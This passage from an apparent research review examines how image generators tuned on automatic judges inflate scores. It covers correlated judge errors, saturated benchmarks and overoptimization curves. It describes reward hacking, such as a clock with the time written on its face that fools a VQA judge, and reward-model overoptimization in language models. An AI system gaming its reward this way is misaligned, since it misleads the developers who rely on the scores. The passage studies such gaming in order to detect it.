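| FLUX.2-dev | Untuned | 83.16 | 66.15 | 73.29 | 52.84 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Flow-GRPO, GenEval 2 reward | 84.54 | 68.39 | 74.98 | 52.73 |
| FLUX.2-dev | CAST | 85.95 | 70.85 | 76.90 | 53.44 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Untuned | 78.02 | 67.14 | 59.60 | 50.68 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Flow-GRPO, GenEval 2 reward | 79.59 | 70.48 | 58.59 | 50.70 |
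| Qwen-Image-2512 | CAST | 80.81 | 72.35 | 60.45 | 51.32 |

The overall scores look high because they appear to score individual elements rather than whole prompts. If errors are independent, the rise from 83.16 to 85.95 on FLUX.2-dev would increase the share of six-element prompts with every element correct from about 33% to 40%. The gain is larger than the variation between image seeds, but Yu and Lu trained each version only once. The same network supplied both the reward and the GenEval 2 score, so the higher score could reflect better images or only images that this network prefers.

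Some GenEval 2 prompts already leave little room for improvement. Untuned FLUX.2-dev scored at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 did so on 93. Yu and Lu therefore also reported results on a subset of 50 hard prompts. They generated 64 images per test prompt with untuned FLUX.2-dev, kept the 100 prompts with the most variable scores, and then took the 50 with the lowest averages. On this subset, CAST gained 1.93 times as much as Flow-GRPO with FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times as much with Qwen-Image-2512. On the full benchmark, the ratios were 2.0 and 1.8.

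This subset favours reinforcement learning. Filtering for variable scores removes the prompts that the base model always solves and those it always fails. This leaves prompts where its attempts differ in score, and GRPO learns from those differences. The subset is therefore a reasonable test of sharpening (solving more reliably what the base model sometimes solves) but a poor test of unlocking (solving what it always failed).

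### Slowing the next saturation

Keeping test prompts private prevents developers from training on them, but CAST's score rose without training on any test prompts. On GenEval, training on a particular prompt also added almost nothing. Privacy would help more if it also covered the templates and the judge, but outsiders could then not check the scores. Whoever holds the prompts would have to run every model, and nobody else could re-examine the failures as Mun and colleagues did for GenEval.

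Templates make it easy to generate new prompts for each round. GenEval 2's vocabulary allows about 109 million prompts of the form "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" alone, and each comes with its questions. Most of the work is in rerunning the older models on the new prompts, which is necessary because a different set of 800 prompts can move a score of 35% by a point or two through chance. New prompts also don't help when developers have trained against the judge. DynEval can take prompts from real users, which are harder to anticipate, but its questions become less reliable on busy images. The overlap between its image-quality questions and those of the larger model used to train it falls from 0.89 with up to five objects to 0.70 with 16 to 20.

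Choosing a judge involves a similar compromise. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models because a commercial judge such as GPT-4o can change or disappear, making old scores impossible to reproduce. But anyone can download an open judge and use it as a reward.

Regular human audits address the problem most directly because they can detect when a judge has gone out of date. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen judges and found that VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than the judge, but less and less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, though they warn that it could drift over a longer period.

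Auditing one model would cost £264 if three people each spent a minute on each of 400 images, at the £13.20 an hour that Hu and colleagues paid their annotators. That would estimate a success rate near 35% to within about 2.4 percentage points (one standard error). Repeating the audit for every new generator and tuning method is harder. More than two years passed between GenEval's two large comparisons with human judgment, and Flow-GRPO, TempFlow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT all appeared in that time.

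## Whether a second evaluator is independent of the first

Human audits are slow and expensive, so most developers check a rising score against a second automatic scorer. When a detector's score and a VQA judge's score both rise, the second score adds little evidence if both scorers pass the same wrong images, so a reader needs to know how often they make the same mistakes.

### How shared mistakes distort agreement

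Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images. To handle errors that are not independent, mark each image 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between the two judges' lists. When both have the error rate $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \varepsilon^2 + \phi\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

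At $\phi = 0.5$, the chance that both judges make the same mistake is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. If one judge has made a mistake, the chance that the other makes it too is 55%, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Judges agree | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
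| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

Two judges agree more often when they make the same mistakes, which also makes the second judge less useful as a check. Two judges that agree on every image may be copies of the same network. The correlation between their scores is misleading for the same reason. Suppose half the images are correct and each judge is wrong on 10% of the correct images and 10% of the incorrect ones. If the judges' errors are independent, their verdicts correlate at 0.64. If their errors correlate at 0.5, their verdicts correlate at 0.82, which looks like better validation.

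Reward tuning can produce a fake gain, where the score rises because tuning produces wrong images that the training scorer passes by mistake. Suppose 10 points of a gain are fake, and the training scorer and a second judge each normally pass 10% of wrong images. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge passes 10% of these images before and after tuning, so its score doesn't change. If their mistakes have a correlation of $\phi = 0.5$, the second judge passes 5% of the wrong images that the training scorer rejects and 55% of those that it accepts. The second judge's score then rises by 5 points, which is half of the fake gain. When the two error rates are equal, this fraction is always $\phi$, provided that tuning doesn't change how the two judges' mistakes are related.

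### Which scorers share parts

Many scorers with different names are built on the same few networks. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks behind the most common rewards, and CLIP appears most often. The original *CLIPScore* (2021) uses CLIP directly to measure the similarity between an image and its caption. PickScore fine-tunes the large CLIP-H version on people's choices between images, according to *Rex* (2025), a paper on reversible sampling methods for image generators. Lin and colleagues list CLIP-H as the starting point for HPSv2 too. ImageReward, another model of human preferences, uses BLIP, a different network that relates images to text.

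| Shared part | Scorer | How the scorer uses it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIPScore | unchanged | *CLIPScore* |
| CLIP | PickScore | fine-tuned on people's choices | *Rex* |
| CLIP | HPSv2 | fine-tuned on people's choices | Lin and colleagues |
| CLIP | Aesthetic Score | small network on top of CLIP's features | Hong and colleagues |
| CLIP | GenEval, colours | compares a cropped object with colour phrases | Kamath and colleagues |
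| BLIP | ImageReward | fine-tuned on people's choices | Hong and colleagues |
| Object detector | GenEval, objects, counts and positions | Mask2Former, trained on COCO | Kamath and colleagues |
| Object detector | T2I-CompBench++, positions and counts | a different detector | Kamath and colleagues |
| Qwen | Soft-TIFA | Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged | Kamath and colleagues |
| Qwen | ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an optimized instruction | Hong and colleagues |
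| Qwen | realism reward in AR-GRPO, a tuning method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an instruction | Hong and colleagues |

Some overlaps are harder to spot. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) notes that the original VQAScore uses a model called CLIP-FlanT5 to answer a question about the image, so it overlaps with CLIP even though its scoring method is different. UnifiedReward, one of the scores Liu and colleagues used to check image quality, is a fine-tuned multimodal language model, so anyone who pairs it with a Qwen judge should check which base model their release uses. A generator can also share components with its scorer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev encode prompts partly with CLIP, so a phrase that CLIP encodes poorly could cause errors in both the generator and a CLIP-based scorer.

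Papers often treat scorers with shared parts as separate evidence. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) describes HPS v2 as complementary in a list of metrics that also includes PickScore, although both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP-H. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) steers each image towards higher scores from ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP during generation, then tests the result on GenEval, whose detectors it describes as independent of those rewards. The detector is independent of them, but the colour check is not, because it uses CLIP.

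The reported scores by skill show how much this could matter. Steering raised the fast version of FLUX.1-dev from 0.67 to 0.80 overall. Counting, which needs only the detector, rose the most, from 0.64 to 0.88. Colours and attribute binding, the two skills with a colour check, account for about 43% of the overall gain, so even if their whole contribution were suspect, more than half of the gain would remain.

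Two evaluators that use different networks can still share biases if they are the same type of scorer. T2I-CompBench++, on which the GenEval-tuned model nearly doubled its 2D position score, uses a different detector from GenEval's. Both detectors may favour the tuned model's plain, well-separated layouts, and if both learned from COCO photographs, they may miss the same objects in unusual settings. A VQA judge would be a more independent check of the same images.

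### Measured error correlations

The clearest measurements of shared errors come from models that judge text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. A Llama vision-language model and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, so adding vision to a language model doesn't remove the mistakes it started with.

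Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $\phi$ directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

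where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. For the nine models this gives 2.2. All nine chose the same answer on 319 items, and the answer was right on only 91% of them. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. Differences in how hard the items were explained little of the shortfall.

Models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading text against written criteria. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers suggest several causes, including similar training data and an overly literal reading of the criteria, but can't separate their effects.

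Asking the same judge again gives even less new information. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models three times on pictures of tangled paths. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

### What the published figures for image judges imply

Hu and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 as judges for GenOlympiad on 365 questions that people had also answered. Gemini agreed with each GPT model on 96.7% of the questions, and the two GPT models agreed with each other on 97.6%. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that their evaluation is robust. It does show that changing the judge would hardly change the scores.

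The figures also allow an estimate of how often Gemini and GPT-5.6 are wrong on the same questions. Gemini differed from the majority human answer on 17 of the 365 questions, and from GPT-5.6 on 12. On a pass-or-fail question, two judges differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, so GPT-5.6 was right on at most 12 of Gemini's 17 errors, and both were wrong on at least five. If GPT-5.6 is as accurate as Gemini, both were wrong on 11 questions, compared with about one if their errors were independent.

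In that case $\phi$ is 0.63. It lies between 0.53 and 0.75 for every accuracy GPT-5.6 could have. Agreement of 96.7% is much higher than the 91% that two equally accurate, independent judges would reach.

The networks may not be the only cause of the shared errors. All three judges answered the same questions and used the same scoring program, so a badly worded question could mislead all of them. Some of the 17 errors may also be the annotators' mistakes, which would make accurate judges all appear wrong. Still, replacing Gemini with a GPT model gives much less than an independent second opinion.

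Other evaluations of image judges report how closely scores match, which doesn't separate shared accuracy from shared error. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) found strong rank correlations between three question-based scorers, including TIFA, and weaker ones between those scorers and CLIPScore. The researchers suggest that the three may be interchangeable because they write or answer their questions in similar ways. *MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark for generating an image from several reference pictures, cites the positive correlation between GPT's and Gemini's scores as proof that its criteria are consistent, but two judges with the same blind spot would also produce a positive correlation.

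Hong and colleagues found such a blind spot in scorers that use very different networks. They collected 202 pairs of images, where both images in a pair had the same prompt but one was clean and the other had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. They then counted how often each scorer preferred the clean image. A tie counted as half, so random choice would score 50%.

| Scorer | Type | Score (%) |
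|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | image quality | 39 |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | 42 |
| DeQA | multimodal language model | 51 |
| HPS | CLIP | 53 |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | multimodal language model | 65 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL, adapted to find defects | 80 |

The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since it still detects a bent tennis racket as a tennis racket. Hong and colleagues don't report which pairs each scorer got wrong, so $\phi$ can't be calculated. But two scorers that do no better than a coin toss would both be wrong on a quarter of the pairs even if their errors were independent. Training on HPS and the detector together still produced images with these defects.

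### The same checks for two different rewards

Whether a scorer is a useful check depends on the reward, as Liu and colleagues' results without the KL penalty show. They used the same five scorers to grade models tuned on GenEval's rules and models tuned on PickScore.

| Scorer | Base model | Tuned on GenEval | Tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 6.15 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
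| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 23.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

With GenEval as the reward, all five scores fell, revealing the damage to the images. With PickScore as the reward, all five rose even though the model had collapsed into a single style and generated nearly the same image from every random seed. Liu and colleagues say quality probably held up because of "overlap between PickScore and evaluation metrics".

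The shared networks are only part of the problem, since ImageReward uses BLIP instead of CLIP. All five scorers grade one image at a time, so adding more scorers of this kind would not have revealed a collapse in variety, which is visible only when comparing several images for the same prompt.

### Choosing and testing the second evaluator

A developer can test a second evaluator in five steps.

1. List the backbone, training data and question format of the training scorer, and choose a check that differs in all of them. For a model tuned on GenEval's detector, a VQA judge that asks about each element is a better choice than another detector. For a model tuned on a Qwen judge, a newer Qwen model is a poor check.
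2. Confirm that the check is accurate on the skill in question. A coin toss is perfectly independent and tells the developer nothing.
3. Have people label a random sample of images from both the base and tuned models, without knowing which model made each one.
4. Count the images that each scorer got wrong and those that both got wrong, and calculate $\phi$ separately for the two models.
5. Report $\phi$ and both error rates next to the usual correlation between scores.

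Han, Fan and colleagues followed the first step fairly well in *EvalMuse-40K*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a reward that uses BLIP-2, then checked the tuned model with four other scorers. Its score rose from 56 to 81 with a Qwen judge and from 51 to 82 with InternVL, another family of vision-language models. PickScore and ImageReward rose too, though ImageReward is the least independent of the four because it has a BLIP backbone. People did not judge the tuned images, so the size of the real gain is uncertain.

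The second step rules out some popular scorers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared scorers with human ratings on T2I-CompBench++ prompts. PickScore's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.30 for 2D position and 0.34 for counting, and ImageReward's was 0.39 and 0.48. A rise in PickScore is therefore weak evidence that a cup is on the correct side of an umbrella.

A developer could start with the labels in EvalMuse-40K, which contains 40,000 images from 20 generators. Three to six people judged each image, including whether it showed each element of the prompt. On the test images, vision-language models that had not been trained on these labels judged only 64% to 68% of elements correctly. If two such judges are each wrong on 32% of elements, they are both wrong on 10% when their errors are independent and on 21% when the correlation between their errors, $\phi$, is 0.5. The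 developer would still need to label images from the tuned model, because it may make different kinds of mistakes.

The calculation in the fourth step needs only four counts. If $n_{11}$ is the number of images that both scorers got wrong, $n_{00}$ the number that both got right, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that only one of them got wrong, then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

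Suppose people label 400 images and each scorer is wrong on 40, including 22 that both get wrong. Then $n_{11} = 22$, $n_{10} = n_{01} = 18$ and $n_{00} = 342$, so $\phi = 7{,}200/14{,}400 = 0.5$. The standard error is about 0.07 because each scorer makes only 40 errors. More accurate scorers make fewer errors, so they need a larger sample for the same precision.

The same labels can show whether the errors change a conclusion. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests image generators' world knowledge, corrected its judge's mistakes on 50 images from five generators and ranked the generators again. Second and third place swapped, and the other ranks stayed the same. Fifty images are too few to settle a close ranking, but a developer comparing two tuned models could use the same method on a larger sample.

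## Where question-answering judges and people part ways on tuned images

Developers usually measure a VQA judge's accuracy on images from ordinary generators, but tuning a generator on that judge changes the images it produces. A wrong image that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more common. The remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the judge misses, so the earlier measurement may overstate its accuracy on the tuned model's images.

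### How tuning raises a judge's error rate

With $p$, $T$ and $F$ as before (the true success rate and the shares of correct and wrong images that the judge accepts), Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted images that are correct, called precision:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a judge has $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.10$, and a benchmark has two prompts. The base model gets the easy prompt right 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. The formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the probability of every accepted image by the same factor, about 55 at $\beta = 0.25$. The numbers then change as follows.

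| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really correct, before tuning | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| Accepted, before tuning | 61% | 12% | 36% |
| Precision, before tuning | 93% | 16% | 81% |
| Really correct, after tuning | 92% | 14% | 53% |
| Accepted, after tuning | 99% | 88% | 93% |
| Precision, after tuning | 93% | 16% | 57% |

The score rises by 57 points and the true success rate by 22. Precision stays the same on each prompt because tuning increases correct and wrong accepted images in the same proportion. It falls for the benchmark because the hard prompt, where most accepted images are wrong, now supplies almost half of all accepted images. The judge's error rate on wrong images, $F$, changes even more. The odds that the judge accepts a wrong image grow by the same factor of 55, so $F$ goes from 10% to 86% on both prompts, although the judge itself has not changed.

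Real training can turn out better or worse than this calculation implies. All prompts share one network, so a model can learn the right answer to a hard prompt from easier ones, as Flow-GRPO's model did with positions. A trick that fools the judge on one prompt can spread to others in the same way. And if the judge returns a probability, a wrong image can get a higher reward than a correct one, and precision then falls on each prompt too.

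### Unfamiliar and distorted images

The mildest test of a judge is a generator that is new to it but that nobody tuned against it. Kamath and colleagues compared three Qwen judges, dating from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. On generators newer than the judge, VQAScore, which asks a single question, lost more agreement with people than Soft-TIFA, which asks separate ones. The table gives each judge's AUROC over all the generators.

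| Judge | VQAScore, original prompts | VQAScore, rewritten prompts | Soft-TIFA, original prompts | Soft-TIFA, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.1 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.8 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 88.8 |

With the Qwen judges, VQAScore lost 3 to 5 points when the prompts were rewritten, while Soft-TIFA lost almost nothing. Some of that loss comes from the mix of generators, since the rewritten set leaves out the two oldest. GPT-4o was an exception, with Soft-TIFA slightly worse than VQAScore, though Kamath and colleagues note that it is unclear what GPT-4o returns as its probabilities. These losses come from unfamiliarity alone, so they are weak evidence of how much worse a judge would do once training began to exploit its mistakes.

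Judges are also lenient about visual flaws. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a vision-language judge with human raters on open-ended image tasks. For relevance to the prompt, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.70, about as high as between two people. On visual flaws, the judge agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and it was too forgiving of unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts.

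Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, which show how this leniency affects the scores a training algorithm receives. The counts below include ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that scores how well an image matches its prompt.

| Scorer | Prefers the clean image | Tie | Prefers the distorted image | Score with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
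| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS never ties, but it chooses the clean image about half the time. When they don't tie, the detector, ORM and UnifiedReward choose the clean image about three quarters of the time, but the detector and ORM tie on more than 70% of the pairs. In Flow-GRPO, a reward that scores the clean and distorted images equally does not train the model to avoid the distortion.

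A tie isn't always a mistake, because people who grade prompt-following and quality separately would also give both pictures full marks for prompt-following. But in some errors, the distorted image scores higher. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the distorted one 1.00, so training on ORM would have favoured the distorted image.

### The clock with the time written on it

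Sabour and colleagues optimized images directly against a VQA judge, without changing the generator's weights. During generation, their method predicts what the finished image will look like, asks a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about that prediction, and adjusts the image to make "yes" more likely. It also generates many candidates in parallel and keeps the most promising.

For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the judge was asked "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?". The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands pointing elsewhere, and the judge gave it a high score. In a sense the answer was right, since the clock did show 4:45, but nobody who asked for an analog clock would accept it.

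This is a single illustrated failure, with no count of how often it happens. The search can also reach pictures the generator would almost never draw by itself, because it follows the judge's gradient. Reinforcement learning methods such as Flow-GRPO can only reinforce what appears among their samples, but this trick would probably appear there because clock faces usually have numbers on them.

### Human labels on tuned and selected images

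Bhatnagar's study comes closest to a direct test because people labelled the same images that the automatic judges scored. It compared single Flow-GRPO images with "picks", the images that a vision-language model chose from 16 base images. The VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt.

There was no particular reason for training on a detector to make the tuned model favour the VQA judge's mistakes, whereas a model similar to that judge chose the picks. The precision figures in the table follow from the pass rates and the human-judged success rates, which were 70.4% for the picks and 75.9% for the tuned model.

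| Judge | Correct images accepted, picks | Correct images accepted, tuned | Wrong images accepted, picks | Wrong images accepted, tuned | Precision, picks | Precision, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA judge | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% | 87% | 94% |
| Detector judge | 78.9% | 89.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 93% | 97% |
| Both must accept | 77.9% | 87.4% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 94% | 97% |

The VQA judge scored the tuned model's success rate at 76.6%, within a point of the human figure. It scored the picks at 77.1%, 6.7 points above the human figure. So a VQA judge can be a good outside check on a generator tuned on something else, but it can be unreliable on images that a similar network has already chosen.

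The samples behind this result are small. The judge accepted 41 of 118 wrong picks (35%) and 18 of 96 wrong tuned images (19%), a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Part of that difference may come from the generators, since the base model's mistakes could be harder to spot than the tuned model's even without a picker. Still, two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong picks in much the same way.

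Most of the disagreement is on difficult prompts, which fits the two-prompt calculation. On the 156 prompts that were hard for either model, people scored the picks 14.1 points behind the tuned model, while the VQA judge scored them 1.9 points behind. On the other 242, people found no gap and the judge scored the picks 2.1 points ahead.

Researchers have already tuned generators directly on a VQA judge, including the two that Yu and Lu tuned on GenEval 2's judge. But no published study seems to have measured the judge's error rates against human labels on such a generator's images from before and after tuning. The indirect evidence is good for the direction of the effect but poor for its size. Choosing one image from 16 is weak optimization compared with training on hundreds of thousands of scored images, so the false-pass rate of a judge used as a reward could be well above 35%. But tuning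 also makes more images correct, which leaves fewer wrong ones for the judge to accept. Until someone measures those error rates, a gain scored by the judge that supplied the reward is best read as an upper limit on the real gain.

The missing experiment would not be very large. Distinguishing a false-pass rate of 10% from one of 30% at nearly three standard errors takes about 60 images from each model that people have judged wrong. If the tuned model is right 90% of the time, people would have to label about 600 of its images to find that many, and far fewer of the base model's.

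### Asking smaller questions

Splitting the prompt into elements helps because it reveals errors even when an image gets most things right. For a FLUX.1-dev image of "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the judge that Kamath and colleagues used gave five elements probabilities close to 1 but gave each of the two counts a probability of less than one in ten million. The geometric mean of the seven probabilities was 0.01, while the arithmetic mean was 0.71.

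Soft-TIFA's advantage over VQAScore shrinks as judges improve. Over all prompts, its AUROC was 6.0 points higher with Qwen2-VL, 4.9 with Qwen2.5-VL and 2.1 with Qwen3-VL.

Sabour and colleagues tried two fixes for the clock. The first was a longer, more explicit question that ruled out the known cheats. This worked when there were only a few cases to exclude, but with four or more conditions the judge's answers became hard to interpret and the search got stuck on mediocre pictures. The second fix, which was more robust, asked three simpler questions about where the hour, minute and second hands point, and added up the scores. Writing the time on the clock face doesn't help with any of the three. However, every check takes three runs of the judge, and whoever writes the questions has to know how clocks work.

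Checklists like this are now used as training rewards. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the judge answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" to each item, and "irrelevant" earns nothing by default. If it earned credit, a generator could learn to leave out the cup and still get the points for its colour.

But splitting a prompt into separate questions doesn't make a judge safe to optimize against. Bhatnagar's VQA judge used separate questions and still accepted a third of the wrong picks. When it was used as the picker instead, the detector judge scored the base model 6.4 points behind the tuned one, compared with 9.6 points for the single-question picker. That is an improvement, but the two pickers are also different networks, so the separate questions may not explain all of it. Questions written from a prompt also cover only what the prompt mentions, so a list for a prompt about handbags and toasters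 would not check whether the toaster has melted.

### Combining judges

Requiring a VQA judge and a detector to agree removes many false passes. In Bhatnagar's data, it cut the share of wrong picks accepted from 34.7% with the VQA judge alone to 11.0%. If the judges' errors were independent, the share would have been below 5%. The detector accepted 16 of the 118 wrong picks, and the VQA judge also accepted 13 of those 16. The correlation between their errors is about 0.4, although one is a detector with a colour classifier and the other a language model with vision. A few of the 13 may be borderline images on which the labeller was strict.

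Requiring both judges to agree also means rejecting correct images that either judge misses. The two-judge rule rejected 22% of the correct picks but 13% of the correct tuned images, because the detector is harsher on the base model's pictures. Most of that difference comes from prompts with colours, where it is about 21 points, compared with 5 on the rest. The rule therefore gave a gap of 10.1 points between the picks and the tuned model, while human judgements gave 5.5. The rule has high precision, but it would favour the tuned model in a comparison of these two models.

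Using several scorers as a combined reward has similar limits. Hong and colleagues tuned the smaller Janus-Pro on different rewards and had GPT-4o grade the results for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. The untuned model scored 0.36. Training raised the score to 0.41 with the detector, 0.45 with HPS, 0.48 with both, and 0.56 with the detector and ArtifactReward. Adding ArtifactReward, which scores a quality the detector doesn't measure, therefore improved realism more than adding HPS, another popular scorer. But ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic score of the HPS-trained model from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o is also a vision-language judge, so these results need a human check as much as the others do.

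*WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a more elaborate combination of four separately trained vision-language rewards, for prompt-following, aesthetics, text and naturalness. The prompt-following reward compares all the images for a prompt as a group instead of scoring them one at a time. The text reward penalizes any visible writing when the prompt doesn't suit it, and the naturalness reward checks for plastic textures and repeated tiny patterns. The developers expected the generator to learn these shortcuts during tuning. A rule against stray writing might have caught the clock if someone had labelled its prompt as unsuited to text.

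### Retraining the judge

ArtifactReward is also the least resource-intensive example of adapting a judge to mistakes that people have seen. Hong and colleagues changed only the judge's instruction, using about 200 labelled images from generators, some clean and some with defects. They started with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, a program collected the images that the judge got wrong, had a model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best separated clean images from defective ones. The final instruction is to look for irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate styles. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

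ArtifactReward scores 80% on the pair test, much higher than the other scorers, but it still prefers the distorted image in 39 of 202 pairs. If the test pairs overlap with the images used to refine the instruction, the 80% also overstates its accuracy. A generator trained on ArtifactReward could exploit the remaining errors.

Marjit and colleagues retrained the network itself to make DynEval, a judge that learned from the verdicts of the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B on images from 36 generators. They gave stronger generators harder prompts so that the failures would be informative. DynEval also lists the objects it finds in the picture and how they relate, then writes questions about their structure and realism. These questions could catch the melted toaster, which questions based on the prompt alone would miss.

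But Marjit and colleagues chose the generators by capability, and the training set doesn't target the mistakes that tuning against a judge produces. People didn't label the training images either, so DynEval is likely to repeat the larger model's mistakes. Training it on human labels of a tuned model's images would address both problems, at least until developers tuned another generator against the new judge. Nobody seems to have published a study that tunes a generator, labels its images by hand, retrains the judge on those labels and tunes again, so we don't know whether the judge would make fewer errors after each round or just different ones.

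## Measuring when a rising score stops meaning better images

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A developer can test for this in an image generator by saving copies of the network during training and scoring each copy with both the training scorer (the proxy) and a more trusted measure (the gold measure, ideally human judgment). The developer then plots both scores against each copy's distance from the base model. As long as both scores rise together, the proxy still tracks image quality. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, more training is making the model worse.

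### The curve for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew this curve for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the people. Gao and colleagues used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, then tuned a language model on one of these. They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the tuned and initial models in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With reinforcement learning, the gold score, counted from the initial model's level, followed

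$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score climbs at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down. The peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. At $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, the whole gain is gone. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, with a proxy that rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$. (In the experiments, the proxy also grew roughly in proportion to $d$.)

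| $d$ | KL in nats | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 14.6 | 0.00 |

Random error in the proxy can't cause this fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of every proxy gain is real, so the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores become unreliable. For GenEval, those would be images unlike the photographs used to train its detector.

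Later work on language models makes the exact form less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of training data and found that the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL. Under its upper bound, 300,000 comparisons support at most 13.3 nats of useful KL. Ten times as many would add 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling on the gain by only 8%.

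An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so selecting the output it rates highest does no harm. Other proxies can cause an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The shape of the curve for an image generator therefore has to be measured.

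### How far an image generator has moved

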